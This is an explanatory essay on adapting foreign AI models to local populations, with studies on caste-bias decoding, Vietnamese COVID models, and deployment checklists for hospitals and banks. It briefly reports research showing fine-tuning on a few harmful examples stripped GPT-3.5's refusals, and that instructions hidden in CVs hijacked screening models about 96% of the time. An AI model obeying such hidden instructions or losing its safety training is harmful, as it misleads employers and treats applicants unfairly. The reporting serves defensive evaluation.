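Developers can also change how a language model picks its words without retraining it. In *A Multi-level Bias Elimination through a Decoding Approach with Knowledge Augmentation*, Mukhopadhyay, Kasat and colleagues (2025) describe AMBEDKAR, a filter for caste and religious bias. One model drafts the text, and a second model, the verifier, checks each word. The verifier has had extra training on 10,000 questions and answers about the equality provisions in India's Constitution, Articles 14 to 17.

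The filter works as follows:

1. The draft model proposes its few most likely next words.
2. Software makes a second version of the request in which a telling word has its opposite meaning, such as "peaceful" for "violent".
3. The verifier calculates how likely each proposed word is after each version.
4. The filter picks the word whose probability changes least between the two.

Suppose the request describes a violent protest by an unnamed community. If "Muslim" has a probability of 0.40 in the violent version and 0.05 in the peaceful one, while "local" has 0.06 in both, the filter picks "local".

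To measure bias, the researchers hid the names of castes and religions in Indian news reports and counted how often a model guessed them correctly. With GPT-2 Large writing and a small Llama model as the verifier, correct guesses of religion fell by an average of 26 percentage points. Correct guesses of caste fell by an average of 15 to 23 points, depending on the pair of models. Each word took about 6% longer to produce. The verifier's constitutional training seems to have mattered, because the caste score fell from 0.54 to 0.31 with an untrained verifier and to 0.15 with a trained one.

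This measure of bias is questionable because a model could score better by being less accurate about Indian politics. If a report about job quotas originally mentioned Dalits, a model counts as biased for predicting "Dalit" but unbiased for wrongly predicting "Muslim".

In one of the paper's examples, the filter removed a complaint of discrimination along with a stereotype. The draft model was asked to complete a statement by an election candidate from an unnamed group who feels discriminated against. It made the speaker a Dalit, but when the filter was applied, the speaker became a teacher who observes that personal identity can influence public engagement. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't capture changes in framing or tone. They also didn't test decisions about people, such as shortlisting, and the draft models they filtered were small and are now old.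 A recruiter who uses a commercial chatbot through its website couldn't install the filter, because it needs the probability of each possible word.

### Fine-tuning an Oxford model in Vietnam

Fine-tuning changes the model itself. The developer starts with the parameters learned abroad and continues training on local examples, usually in small steps so that the model keeps most of what it has learned.

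In *Generalizability assessment of AI models across hospitals*, Yang, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) report the most informative test of this between countries, using the British COVID-19 screening model in Vietnam. They trained it on Oxford patients, 701 with COVID-19 and a much larger group from before the pandemic. They tested it on 1,820 patients at the Hospital for Tropical Diseases in Ho Chi Minh City and 1,611 at the National Hospital for Tropical Diseases in Hanoi. The Vietnamese hospitals took the most severe cases, and 75% of the patients in Ho Chi Minh City and 65% in Hanoi had COVID-19, compared with about 5% in the Oxford training data.

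The Vietnamese records had only 14 of the 25 inputs that the British model normally used. The missing inputs included counts of two kinds of white blood cell, eosinophils and basophils, that had strongly influenced the model's predictions in Britain. The researchers therefore trained a version on the 14 shared inputs. On other British patients, this version had a c-statistic of about 0.76 to 0.82, compared with 0.86 to 0.89 for earlier models with all the inputs.

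For fine-tuning, they used the earliest 20% of patients at one Vietnamese hospital, either about 364 people in Ho Chi Minh City or 322 in Hanoi. They used the next 20% to set the threshold and the rest for testing. They also trained models from scratch on the same small fine-tuning groups. The table gives the c-statistics, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Model | Tested in Ho Chi Minh City | Tested in Hanoi |
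|---|---|---|
| Oxford model, unchanged | 0.577 | 0.515 |
| Oxford model, fine-tuned in Ho Chi Minh City | 0.707 | 0.653 |
| Oxford model, fine-tuned in Hanoi | 0.656 | 0.650 |
| New model, trained in Ho Chi Minh City | 0.664 | 0.639 |
| New model, trained in Hanoi | 0.608 | 0.662 |

Yang and colleagues reported no separate result for the Oxford model with a Vietnamese threshold, but their other figures show that changing the threshold could have achieved little. In Hanoi, the unchanged model had a sensitivity of 83% and a specificity of 16%. Declaring 83% of patients positive at random would do just as well. Moving the threshold would trade missed cases for false alarms at about the same rate as guessing. Correcting for the base rate in Ho Chi Minh City would multiply every patient's odds by about 56 and leave their ranking unchanged.

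Fine-tuning improved the ranking at both hospitals. In Ho Chi Minh City, the fine-tuned model also beat the one trained there from scratch, by 0.707 to 0.664, so the British data still helped. In Hanoi, the model trained from scratch did slightly better than the fine-tuned one, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

Even the fine-tuned models performed poorly, flagging around six in ten of the patients who didn't have COVID-19. One reason is that the task was harder. In a British emergency department, a model has to distinguish COVID-19 patients from everyone else who comes in, including people with broken legs. The Vietnamese patients were in intensive care, and many of those without COVID-19 had another serious infection, such as bacterial pneumonia, which produces similar blood results.

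Local models trained on the same 14 inputs recovered roughly half of the drop from the British results, so that share was avoidable transfer failure. The rest might reflect the harder task, but the local models were trained on only about 300 patients and could have recovered more with more data.

The researchers also filled in each Vietnamese patient's missing inputs by blending values from the most similar British patients. This raised the unchanged model's c-statistic in Ho Chi Minh City from 0.577 to 0.590, a small but statistically significant gain. The improvement wasn't significant in Hanoi or after fine-tuning. Because the filled-in blood results come from British patients, the method brings back some of the original problem.

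Some errors in the Vietnamese data had a simpler remedy. The lowest haemoglobin value was 11 grams per litre, which is barely compatible with life. The researchers suspected a unit error, because some places record haemoglobin in grams per decilitre, and 11 grams per decilitre is 110 grams per litre, an ordinary value for a sick patient. They left such values in to keep the test realistic. A hospital adopting the model should check the units first, since converting one column takes much less work than fine-tuning.

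### Results in other places

Other medical models also tend to do worse abroad, but by very different amounts. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* tested ten models trained on British X-rays. The models lost only a little accuracy at another British hospital group but did poorly on foreign images. The review *Evaluating AI-driven precision oncology for breast cancer in low- and middle-income countries* found that models lost accuracy consistently but often only slightly. One that predicts response to a cancer drug had a c-statistic of 0.996 on mostly Western patients and 0.980 in Guangdong, China, so a hospital there would have little reason to fine-tune it.

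When a model does lose accuracy, adapting it usually works better with more local data. *External validation and adaptation of the Computational Barthel Index Tool* examined the use in US nursing homes of a model that predicts how well patients will manage daily activities, such as washing and dressing. The model performed noticeably worse there, but adaptation restored much of its ability to rank patients, and the results generally improved as researchers added local records. Both populations were American, so the study is better evidence of how adaptation works than of how much it can help when a model moves between countries.

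### Pooling both countries' patients

A provider could instead train one model on both countries' data from the start. Yang, Clifton and colleagues (2024) did this in *Mitigating Machine Learning Bias Between High Income and Low-Middle Income Countries*, using data from the four British hospital groups and the hospital in Ho Chi Minh City, and set a single threshold for all the hospitals. Only 1,092 of the 42,385 training patients (2.6%) were Vietnamese.

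They also tried to make the model treat the hospitals more equally. They dropped respiratory rate, an input that differed greatly between the two countries. Another method, adversarial debiasing, trains a second network to predict which hospital a patient came from, and trains the main model to make that prediction difficult. A third method used reinforcement learning, in which the model earns rewards for correct answers. The researchers designed the rewards to discourage differences between hospitals.

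| Model | c-statistic, Vietnamese hospital | Specificity, Vietnamese hospital | Specificity, all hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.723 | 17.0% | 76.1% |
| Without respiratory rate | 0.694 | 20.5% | 67.4% |
| Adversarial debiasing | 0.757 | 22.7% | 77.3% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.781 | 23.9% | 71.6% |
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 0.836 | 15.9% | 78.8% |

XGBoost, a standard method that combines many decision trees, ranked the Vietnamese patients best without any debiasing. Yet it flagged 84% of those who didn't have COVID-19. The threshold was the problem, because it was based almost entirely on British patients. A local threshold could have helped a great deal here, unlike in Hanoi, because the model already ranked the patients fairly well.

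Dropping respiratory rate narrowed the gap in false alarms between hospitals, mainly because British patients got more of them, and made the model worse at ranking Vietnamese patients. A fairness audit would have recorded the narrower gap as an improvement. Reinforcement learning was more beneficial because it improved the ranking in Vietnam and reduced false alarms there, although the reduction amounts to only about six of the roughly 90 Vietnamese test patients without COVID-19.

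Yang and colleagues suggest that respiratory rate differed so much because nurses on a busy Vietnamese ward may not have counted breaths carefully unless a patient looked unwell. The hospital also used non-digital thermometers under the arm, which give less precise readings. Better measurement would help any model that uses these inputs, including one built in Vietnam.

### Side effects of fine-tuning

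A model can lose old abilities as it gains new ones, which engineers call catastrophic forgetting. In their British study, Yang and colleagues tried to limit this by changing the model in small steps, but warned that this may not be enough when the new patients are very different. In a larger network, a developer can also freeze some layers so that only the others change. A bank that hires only in Mumbai may not need its model to stay accurate in Chicago. The loss matters more when the model's users still include people whom the original version served well. When Jaiswal and colleagues retrained DeepFace, for instance, its accuracy for women rose sharply but its accuracy for men fell.

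Fine-tuning can also weaken a language model's safety training. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples for less than 20 US cents, and the model then followed harmful instructions it would previously have refused. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data also weakened its refusals, though less. The model is old, but the finding is a good reason for deployers to repeat the provider's safety tests after any fine-tuning. A chatbot fine-tuned on Indian personnel files might answer questions about local jobs better but also become more willing to sort applicants by surname.

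Local data can also cause harm directly if they reflect a bank's past caste preferences or come from an unusual part of the population, like the film stars' faces in the Indian police system. Training a hiring score on employees' job performance is safer than training it on who was hired, though performance data still leave out rejected applicants.

Fine-tuning on well-chosen data can teach a model local norms. In the test of Iranian *taarof*, training Llama 3 on good and bad examples brought its performance close to that of native speakers. But politeness is a favourable case, because Iranians largely agree on the right answer and can write examples of it. There is no equally simple set of examples for judging whether an applicant will be good at a job.

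### Models built in the target country

A locally built model can use local inputs and categories from the start, but it isn't always much more accurate than an imported one. *Classifying abnormalities in chest radiographs from Vietnam using deep learning* reports that a model trained on Vietnamese X-rays classified 84.2% of images correctly, compared with 79.6% for a model trained on foreign images and tested on Vietnamese ones. Their F1 scores, which combine sensitivity with the share of flags that are right, were almost the same, at 0.668 and 0.653. The figures come from separate studies, so differences between the test images could explain some or all of the gap.

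"Local" may also have to mean an area smaller than a country or a group of poor countries. *Evaluating the generalisability of region-naïve machine learning algorithms* found that models for diagnosing epilepsy in low-resource settings did poorly in regions missing from their training data. Similarly, a hiring model trained on applicants in Mumbai might need to be tested in rural Bihar before an employer used it there.

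Some national language models are local adaptations of foreign models, while others are trained from scratch. Sarvam, an Indian company, made its Hindi model OpenHathi by further training Meta's Llama 2. The Brazilian company Maritaca AI began its Sabiá models in 2023 by further training existing models, including Meta's LLaMA, on Portuguese text. BharatGen, a government-funded project led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, trained its Param-1 model from scratch in Hindi and English, with about a quarter of the text in Hindi.

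Sabiá's developers compared their models with the originals on 14 sets of Portuguese questions and tasks, including Brazil's national school-leaving exam. The further training improved the results considerably, and the developers attributed most of the gain to knowledge of Brazil rather than to better Portuguese. This is one of the clearer demonstrations that training on local text can improve a model built abroad. However, the tests measured knowledge and language skills, but not whether the model treats *preta*, *parda* and *branca* applicants alike.

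A model can learn a lot about a country without becoming fairer, because local text also contains local prejudice. Training on more Indian text should make a model less likely to assume that its user lives in the United States, but it could strengthen the link between a Dalit surname and manual work. The Indian model Sarvam 105B showed large pay gaps in *RupeeBias*, which is a reason to give national models the same caste audit as imported ones.

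## Is local evaluation enough, or must the model be retrained?

Most people who study imported models agree that someone should test them locally, but they disagree about what should follow. Some would use any model that passes and reject or restrict any that fails. Some would fine-tune the model on local data. Others think neither approach does much good where the people affected have no power over the system.

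### Test the model and leave it alone

The argument for evaluation alone is that local tests reveal the failures that matter, and a deployer who knows about them can reject the model or limit its use. On this view, it is better to leave the model unchanged because retraining costs more, needs sensitive data and may teach the model local prejudice.

The clearest recent defence of local evaluation without retraining comes from cancer diagnosis. *Validation of Diagnostic Artificial Intelligence Models for Prostate Pathology* (Muhammad Ali, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) tested three models that had learned to grade prostate cancer from 51,247 Swedish and Norwegian slides. The test used 339 slides from 185 patients at a private hospital in Erbil, in Iraq's Kurdistan region. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the models agreed with pathologists at 0.801, and the pathologists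 agreed with each other at 0.799. The paper concludes that hospitals may be able to validate and deploy such tools without "massive local retraining efforts".

Prostate tissue is a favourable case, because a tumour looks much the same under a microscope in Erbil and Stockholm, whereas a good CV in Mumbai may look different from one in Chicago. The test also left out some local conditions, because the researchers made fresh slides where old ones had faded and scanned all the slides in Sweden.

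Some evidence suggests that local text carries local prejudice. *AmchiBias* (2026) tested five language models on pairs of sentences about groups in the Indian state of Goa, where an unbiased model would prefer the stereotyped version half the time. On the English caste pairs, the models preferred it 53.5% to 67.3% of the time, and three of the five were significantly above chance. The researchers attribute this to the caste hierarchy in Indian web text. But they did not compare models before and after fine-tuning, so the result shows a risk of local data rather than an effect of retraining.

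Local evaluation requires sensitive data, as retraining does, so privacy is only a limited reason to prefer evaluation. To test a score properly, a Mumbai bank needs its applicants' castes and later job performance. The main difference is that the bank can keep test data to itself, while fine-tuning may mean sending data to the provider.

A bigger difficulty is that tests find only the failures they are designed to detect. *ImplicitBBQ* (2026) tested language models with questions about people whose group the text either named or only implied. When the text implied a person's caste and gave no evidence for an answer, open-weight models had an average bias score of 0.60, where 0 means no bias. Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.23 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 0.15. When the text contained the answer, scores for implied caste were at most 0.14. An auditor who used only questions answered in the text could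 therefore miss most of the bias.

Better tests can answer that objection, but they can't make a deployer act on the results. Galdon Clavell and Magaard delivered their critical audit of the Latin American child-welfare model in March 2020. The institutions that commissioned it never published it, and the auditors assume the model is still scoring children. They warn that when the provider, the model's records and the people affected are in different countries, each organisation can claim that another is responsible. Retraining arguably wouldn't have helped either if nobody was willing to act, but the case for evaluation alone depends on the deployer being willing to give up a model it has paid for.

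### Fine-tune the model on local data

Supporters of fine-tuning point out that measuring a fault doesn't remove it. If the fault lies in what the model has learned, changing the threshold won't remove it either. A deployer with no other model and too few staff to do the work by hand can't simply refuse to use the model.

Fine-tuning can correct some of a model's learned faults. The British COVID-19 model was little better than guessing in Vietnam until researchers fine-tuned it. Developers in Africa report gains too. In *Evaluating Fine-Tuned and Base Language Models in Maternal and Vaccination Healthcare*, Ajibade, Odunsi and colleagues (2026) describe how HelpMum, a Nigerian organisation, fine-tuned a Llama model on more than 36,000 questions and answers about maternal health. The model's overall rating rose by 4.9%. *Aletheia* (2026), which presents an offline diagnostic tool for clinics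 in Uganda, reports larger gains on African cases that standard benchmarks leave out. However, the tool's developers based the probabilities of different diagnoses on their own clinical knowledge rather than on patient records, so the gains may partly measure how well the model learned to agree with them. The developers plan a study of at least 500 patients.

Refusing to use a model can also cause harm, because a clinic without a doctor may have to choose between an imperfect model and no advice. Funding can increase dependence on a model. Galdon Clavell and Magaard discuss a $200 million partnership between Anthropic and the Gates Foundation, announced in May 2026, for health, education and economic programmes in low- and middle-income countries. They expect many services to rely on a single commercial model, which a health ministry could not easily replace.

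But fine-tuning can fail even when it is the only option. *Cross-Device Transfer of a Hospital-Trained Fetal Head Circumference Model* (2026) tried to adapt a hospital model to a cheap handheld ultrasound probe. Fine-tuning on two images made the model worse at tracing even those two images and nearly doubled its rate of gross failures. The error then fell by about 0.75 mm each time the number of images doubled. A clinic with only a handful of scans would have done better to use the original model. Ajibade and colleagues also warn that poor data can make a model worse.

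Local training doesn't guarantee local knowledge either. *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared US models with "sovereign" ones, which companies or institutions build to reflect their own country's language and culture. On questions about Korea, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 87.6% and the Korean HyperClovaX 71.7%. In Thai, GPT-4o beat a local adaptation of Llama 3 by about 27 points. China was an exception, with Alibaba's Qwen2-72B scoring 85.3% and GPT-4o 81.7%. These models are old, and the Thai one was small, so the results show only that a strong foreign model can beat a weak local one. Judging whether the Thai training failed would require comparing the adapted model with the original Llama 3.

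Fine-tuning also creates a need for more testing, so it can supplement local evaluation but can't replace it. *Thomson* (2026), a report on adapting leading models for institutions that want control over their own AI, warns that a model may lose the very abilities that tests of its new task don't measure. The developers therefore also tested general abilities and asked practising lawyers to judge the answers.

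Another approach, which *One Patient, Many Contexts* (2025) proposes for medicine, is to train one model on data from many places so that it can switch between countries' guidelines, diseases and resources. That could spare each country from adapting its own model, but somebody would still have to collect good data from every country.

### The "window dressing" argument

Sambasivan and colleagues doubt that changing a model's outputs is enough. In an earlier workshop paper, *Non-portability of Algorithmic Fairness in India* (2020), Sambasivan, Arnesen and colleagues wrote that optimising a model's fairness alone can be "mere tokenism" in India.

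They begin with the distance between the people who build models and the people whom the models harm. Interviewees described Indian AI engineers as mostly men from privileged castes and classes, with little experience of discrimination. About half the population was offline at the time and so barely appeared in the data. People with a complaint had nowhere to take it. Under these conditions, a fairer model can leave most of the injustice in place while making the system look respectable.

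One interviewee described a blind passenger who had chosen to pay for a ride electronically. The driver insisted on cash and drove off, and the passenger had no way to report it. Fine-tuning the model that matches drivers with passengers would not have helped. Automation can also remove existing help. When a central server determines who receives welfare, people may lose the local official who could have told them why a payment had stopped.

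Barcomb and colleagues (2026) take a similar view. They worry that work on improving AI gives it a "veneer of respectability", and note that some communities object to a system's existence rather than its error rates. Galdon Clavell and Magaard strongly favour evaluation, but also stress the surrounding institutions. They observe that a landslide warning is only as useful as the state's ability to get it to the village and rescue people.

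One objection is that a better model helps people even if nothing else changes. If fine-tuning raises a hiring score's sensitivity for Dalits from 60% to 80%, 20 more of every 100 suitable Dalit applicants get an interview. Making them wait for a better complaints system would be hard to justify.

Sambasivan and colleagues' roadmap includes adapting data and models to India, alongside giving marginalised communities a role in design and strengthening the journalists, researchers and courts that can hold developers to account. Barcomb and colleagues also want research on adapting models across cultures. Both groups claim only that technical changes are insufficient by themselves. Their evidence comes mainly from interviews and examples, and nobody seems to have compared the same model in places with and without effective redress. One suggestion from the interviews is to copy India's social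 audits, in which villagers check official records at public hearings.

### A salary adviser that is always right

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a foreign chatbot on Indian pay records until it predicts every salary exactly. It would then predict 1,000,000 rupees a year for a Brahmin engineer and 850,000 for a Dalit engineer with the same job, degree and experience, if that is what they earn. These figures are invented, but Nair and colleagues cite research showing that substantial caste pay gaps remain in India after accounting for education and experience.

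The table compares this adviser with two others that ignore caste.

| Adviser | Figure for the Dalit engineer | Figure for the Brahmin engineer | Average error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts actual pay | 850,000 | 1,000,000 | 0 | 16.2% |
| Gives both the average | 925,000 | 925,000 | 75,000 | 0% |
| Gives both the higher figure | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 75,000 | 0% |

No local model could predict pay better than the perfect adviser, so it has no transfer failure left. Yet its greater accuracy has made it more unfair, with a gap twice the 8.1% that Gemini 3 Flash averaged across all types of identity in *RupeeBias*. The other two advisers have the same average error, so accuracy can't help to choose between them, although the Dalit engineer would clearly prefer the one that suggests a million.

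Whether the perfect adviser does harm depends partly on whether the engineer asks what pay to expect or what pay to demand, a distinction that Nair and colleagues make. 850,000 is an accurate forecast, which the engineer may want to know, but it is bad advice on what to demand, because an engineer who asks for 850,000 is unlikely to receive more. The employer then records another Dalit salary of 850,000, and a developer who retrains the adviser on that record will find it as accurate as before.

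*AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (2026) found that stating that a user was male raised the salary chatbots recommended by an average of $2,408. Comparing that figure with the actual pay gap would show whether the advice was realistic, but not whether it was acceptable.

Whether a pay gap is legal depends on the employer and on who is paid less. If a state-owned Indian company used the perfect adviser to set pay, it would have to defend the caste gap under the Constitution. A private company would usually have no such duty. But if the gap were between a man and a woman doing the same work, the Code on Wages would forbid it at either company. So using a model that fits local data perfectly can still be illegal, or legal but unfair.

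This example poses a problem for all three positions. The adviser would score perfectly on an accuracy test, so a tester has to decide what the advice is for before choosing a test. Fine-tuning produced the unfair advice, but it could also correct it if the developer trained the adviser to suggest a million to both engineers. Even then, the employer could refuse to pay the Dalit engineer that much, and the adviser couldn't prevent it.

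### Five questions, in order

A deployer can avoid much unnecessary work by asking the following questions in order.

1. Is the use lawful at all? If it isn't, a more accurate model would only do the unlawful thing better.
2. Does the rule belong outside the model? People or ordinary software can apply quotas, legal limits and emergency rules more reliably. The child-welfare model gave great weight to substance abuse by the mother, which appeared in only 0.3% of its training records. Galdon Clavell and Magaard advised removing such rare signals and handling them with explicit rules.
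3. Does the fault vanish with a new threshold or recalibration? These are cheap and easy to reverse.
4. Is there enough trustworthy local data? If there is, fine-tuning may help. If not, the deployer should restrict the model or do without it.
5. Who can stop the system? Somebody needs the information, authority and motive to do so. In Buenos Aires, two civil-society organisations had to go to court before a judge declared the city's face recognition system unconstitutional.

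Before recalibrating, the deployer should find out why the scores are wrong. In *Against reflexive recalibration*, Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) imagine a cancer model from Hospital A that gives inaccurate risks at Hospital B because the two grade tumours differently. If Hospital B is about to adopt Hospital A's grading, a recalibrated model would be wrong as soon as it switched. In other cases a simple correction works well. *Validation of a prognostic model for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD)* found that a lung disease model ranked patients about equally well in different places and periods, while the accuracy of its risk estimates varied. Shifting all the estimates up or down generally worked consistently.

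### A hospital risk score

Suppose a São Paulo hospital buys a US model that scores patients' risk of deteriorating and warns staff, and the model has the same faults as Brazil's Robot Laura. The hospital can lawfully use it because the LGPD lets health services process health data for treatment. Some rules belong outside the model. For example, a nurse should come whenever a patient's oxygen reading is dangerously low, whatever the score.

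Changing the threshold needs care because some overprediction may be deliberate. Robot Laura predicted death for 26.2% of women and 31.2% of men, but only 12.3% of women and 17.4% of men died. This overprediction was intended to miss fewer patients in danger. Raising the threshold to correct it would reduce false alarms but miss more of these patients. Even so, the system missed too many women aged 18 to 39. Its auditors recommended warning staff about this, recalibrating near the threshold and testing again. A lower threshold for young women would catch more of those in danger if the score ranks their risk reasonably well. Otherwise, the model needs better inputs or fine-tuning.

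Hospitals have good data on what happened to each patient. At a death rate of 12.3%, a sample of about 813 women would include 100 deaths, but young women die much less often, so hospitals would probably have to pool their records to reach that number for them. Swaminathan and colleagues note that about 5,000 US hospitals have intensive care units, many with fewer than five beds, and that a separate study at each would be impractical. They would rather find causes that explain errors across many hospitals.

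Doctors can ignore false alarms, but the hospital should continue its normal checks to catch patients the score misses. It should also give a senior doctor the power to switch the score off. With those safeguards, the hospital could reasonably use the score before fine-tuning the model.

### The Mumbai hiring tool

The state-owned bank in Mumbai may use the US hiring score to rank applicants, but the reservation rules belong outside the model.

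The same is true of exceptions. Roy and colleagues distinguish judging whether a CV shows a qualification from waiving the requirement, which only certain staff may do. In their tests of language models that screen CVs, unauthorised requests from insiders succeeded about 65% of the time without proper safeguards. Instructions that applicants had hidden in their CVs succeeded about 96% of the time. Clear permissions and labels cut the success rate to as little as 1% for insider requests and below 6% for hidden instructions. For a public job, even 1% is a good reason not to let the model make the final decision on exceptions.

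If suitable applicants merely score too low, a lower threshold may be enough. Roy and colleagues recommend small pilot studies to calibrate a screening tool for each kind of job. If the score ranks Dalit applicants in the wrong order, the bank would need to fine-tune the model, but ten suitable Dalit applicants provide too little data for that. The bank managers' past performance ratings may also be prejudiced. Until the bank can pool better data with other banks, it should not reject anyone because of the score.

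Rejected applicants can challenge a state-owned bank in court, though they would need to know how it used the score. A private employer would have fewer legal duties and less reason to stop using the tool, so it should appoint someone outside the recruitment team who can suspend it.

### The São Paulo credit score

A São Paulo bank may score borrowers without their consent, but it must explain and review automated refusals when asked. Legal limits on the data the score may use, and any cap on repayments as a share of income, should be enforced outside the model.

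Suppose the US model gives low scores to people who pay for household goods in instalments. If it still ranks those people correctly among themselves, the bank can raise their scores by a fixed amount. If it confuses reliable borrowers with unreliable ones, the bank will have to fine-tune it.

This bank is the best placed of the three deployers to do so. It learns within months or years whether borrowers repay, and it lends to many more people than it hires. If 5% of 50,000 past borrowers defaulted, it has 2,500 defaults to learn from. Those records don't include people it refused, so it could make small loans to a random sample of applicants just below the threshold and see who repays. It also needs a contract that lets it obtain the reasons for each score and return to an earlier version of the model. The employee who reviews refusals must be able to overrule the score and report repeated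 errors to someone who can suspend the model.

### Where reasonable people would still differ

One disagreement is about whether to treat groups differently. A separate threshold for young women could save lives, but some doctors would object to using sex in the decision. Race is a harder case. Swaminathan and colleagues point out that shifting a model's estimates for one ethnic group is equivalent to adding a coefficient for race. The "Black" multiplier in the kidney formula was such a coefficient, and it made estimates worse in Brazil and Congo. A hospital could accept a separate threshold only where it knows why the groups differ, or it could accept any that improves predictions for local patients.

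People also disagree about what to do when there is too little evidence. A cautious employer would refuse to use a score it can't test properly on Dalits. But Roy and colleagues cite experiments that found discrimination by human recruiters in India's private sector, so rejecting the model doesn't guarantee fairer treatment. How much evidence an employer should require before using the model depends on how bad its existing process is, and few employers have measured that.

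The order of the questions is debatable. Leaving "Who can stop the system?" until last is efficient because the earlier questions may settle the matter. Someone persuaded by Sambasivan and colleagues would ask it first, and would not spend money adapting a system that the people it harms cannot challenge.
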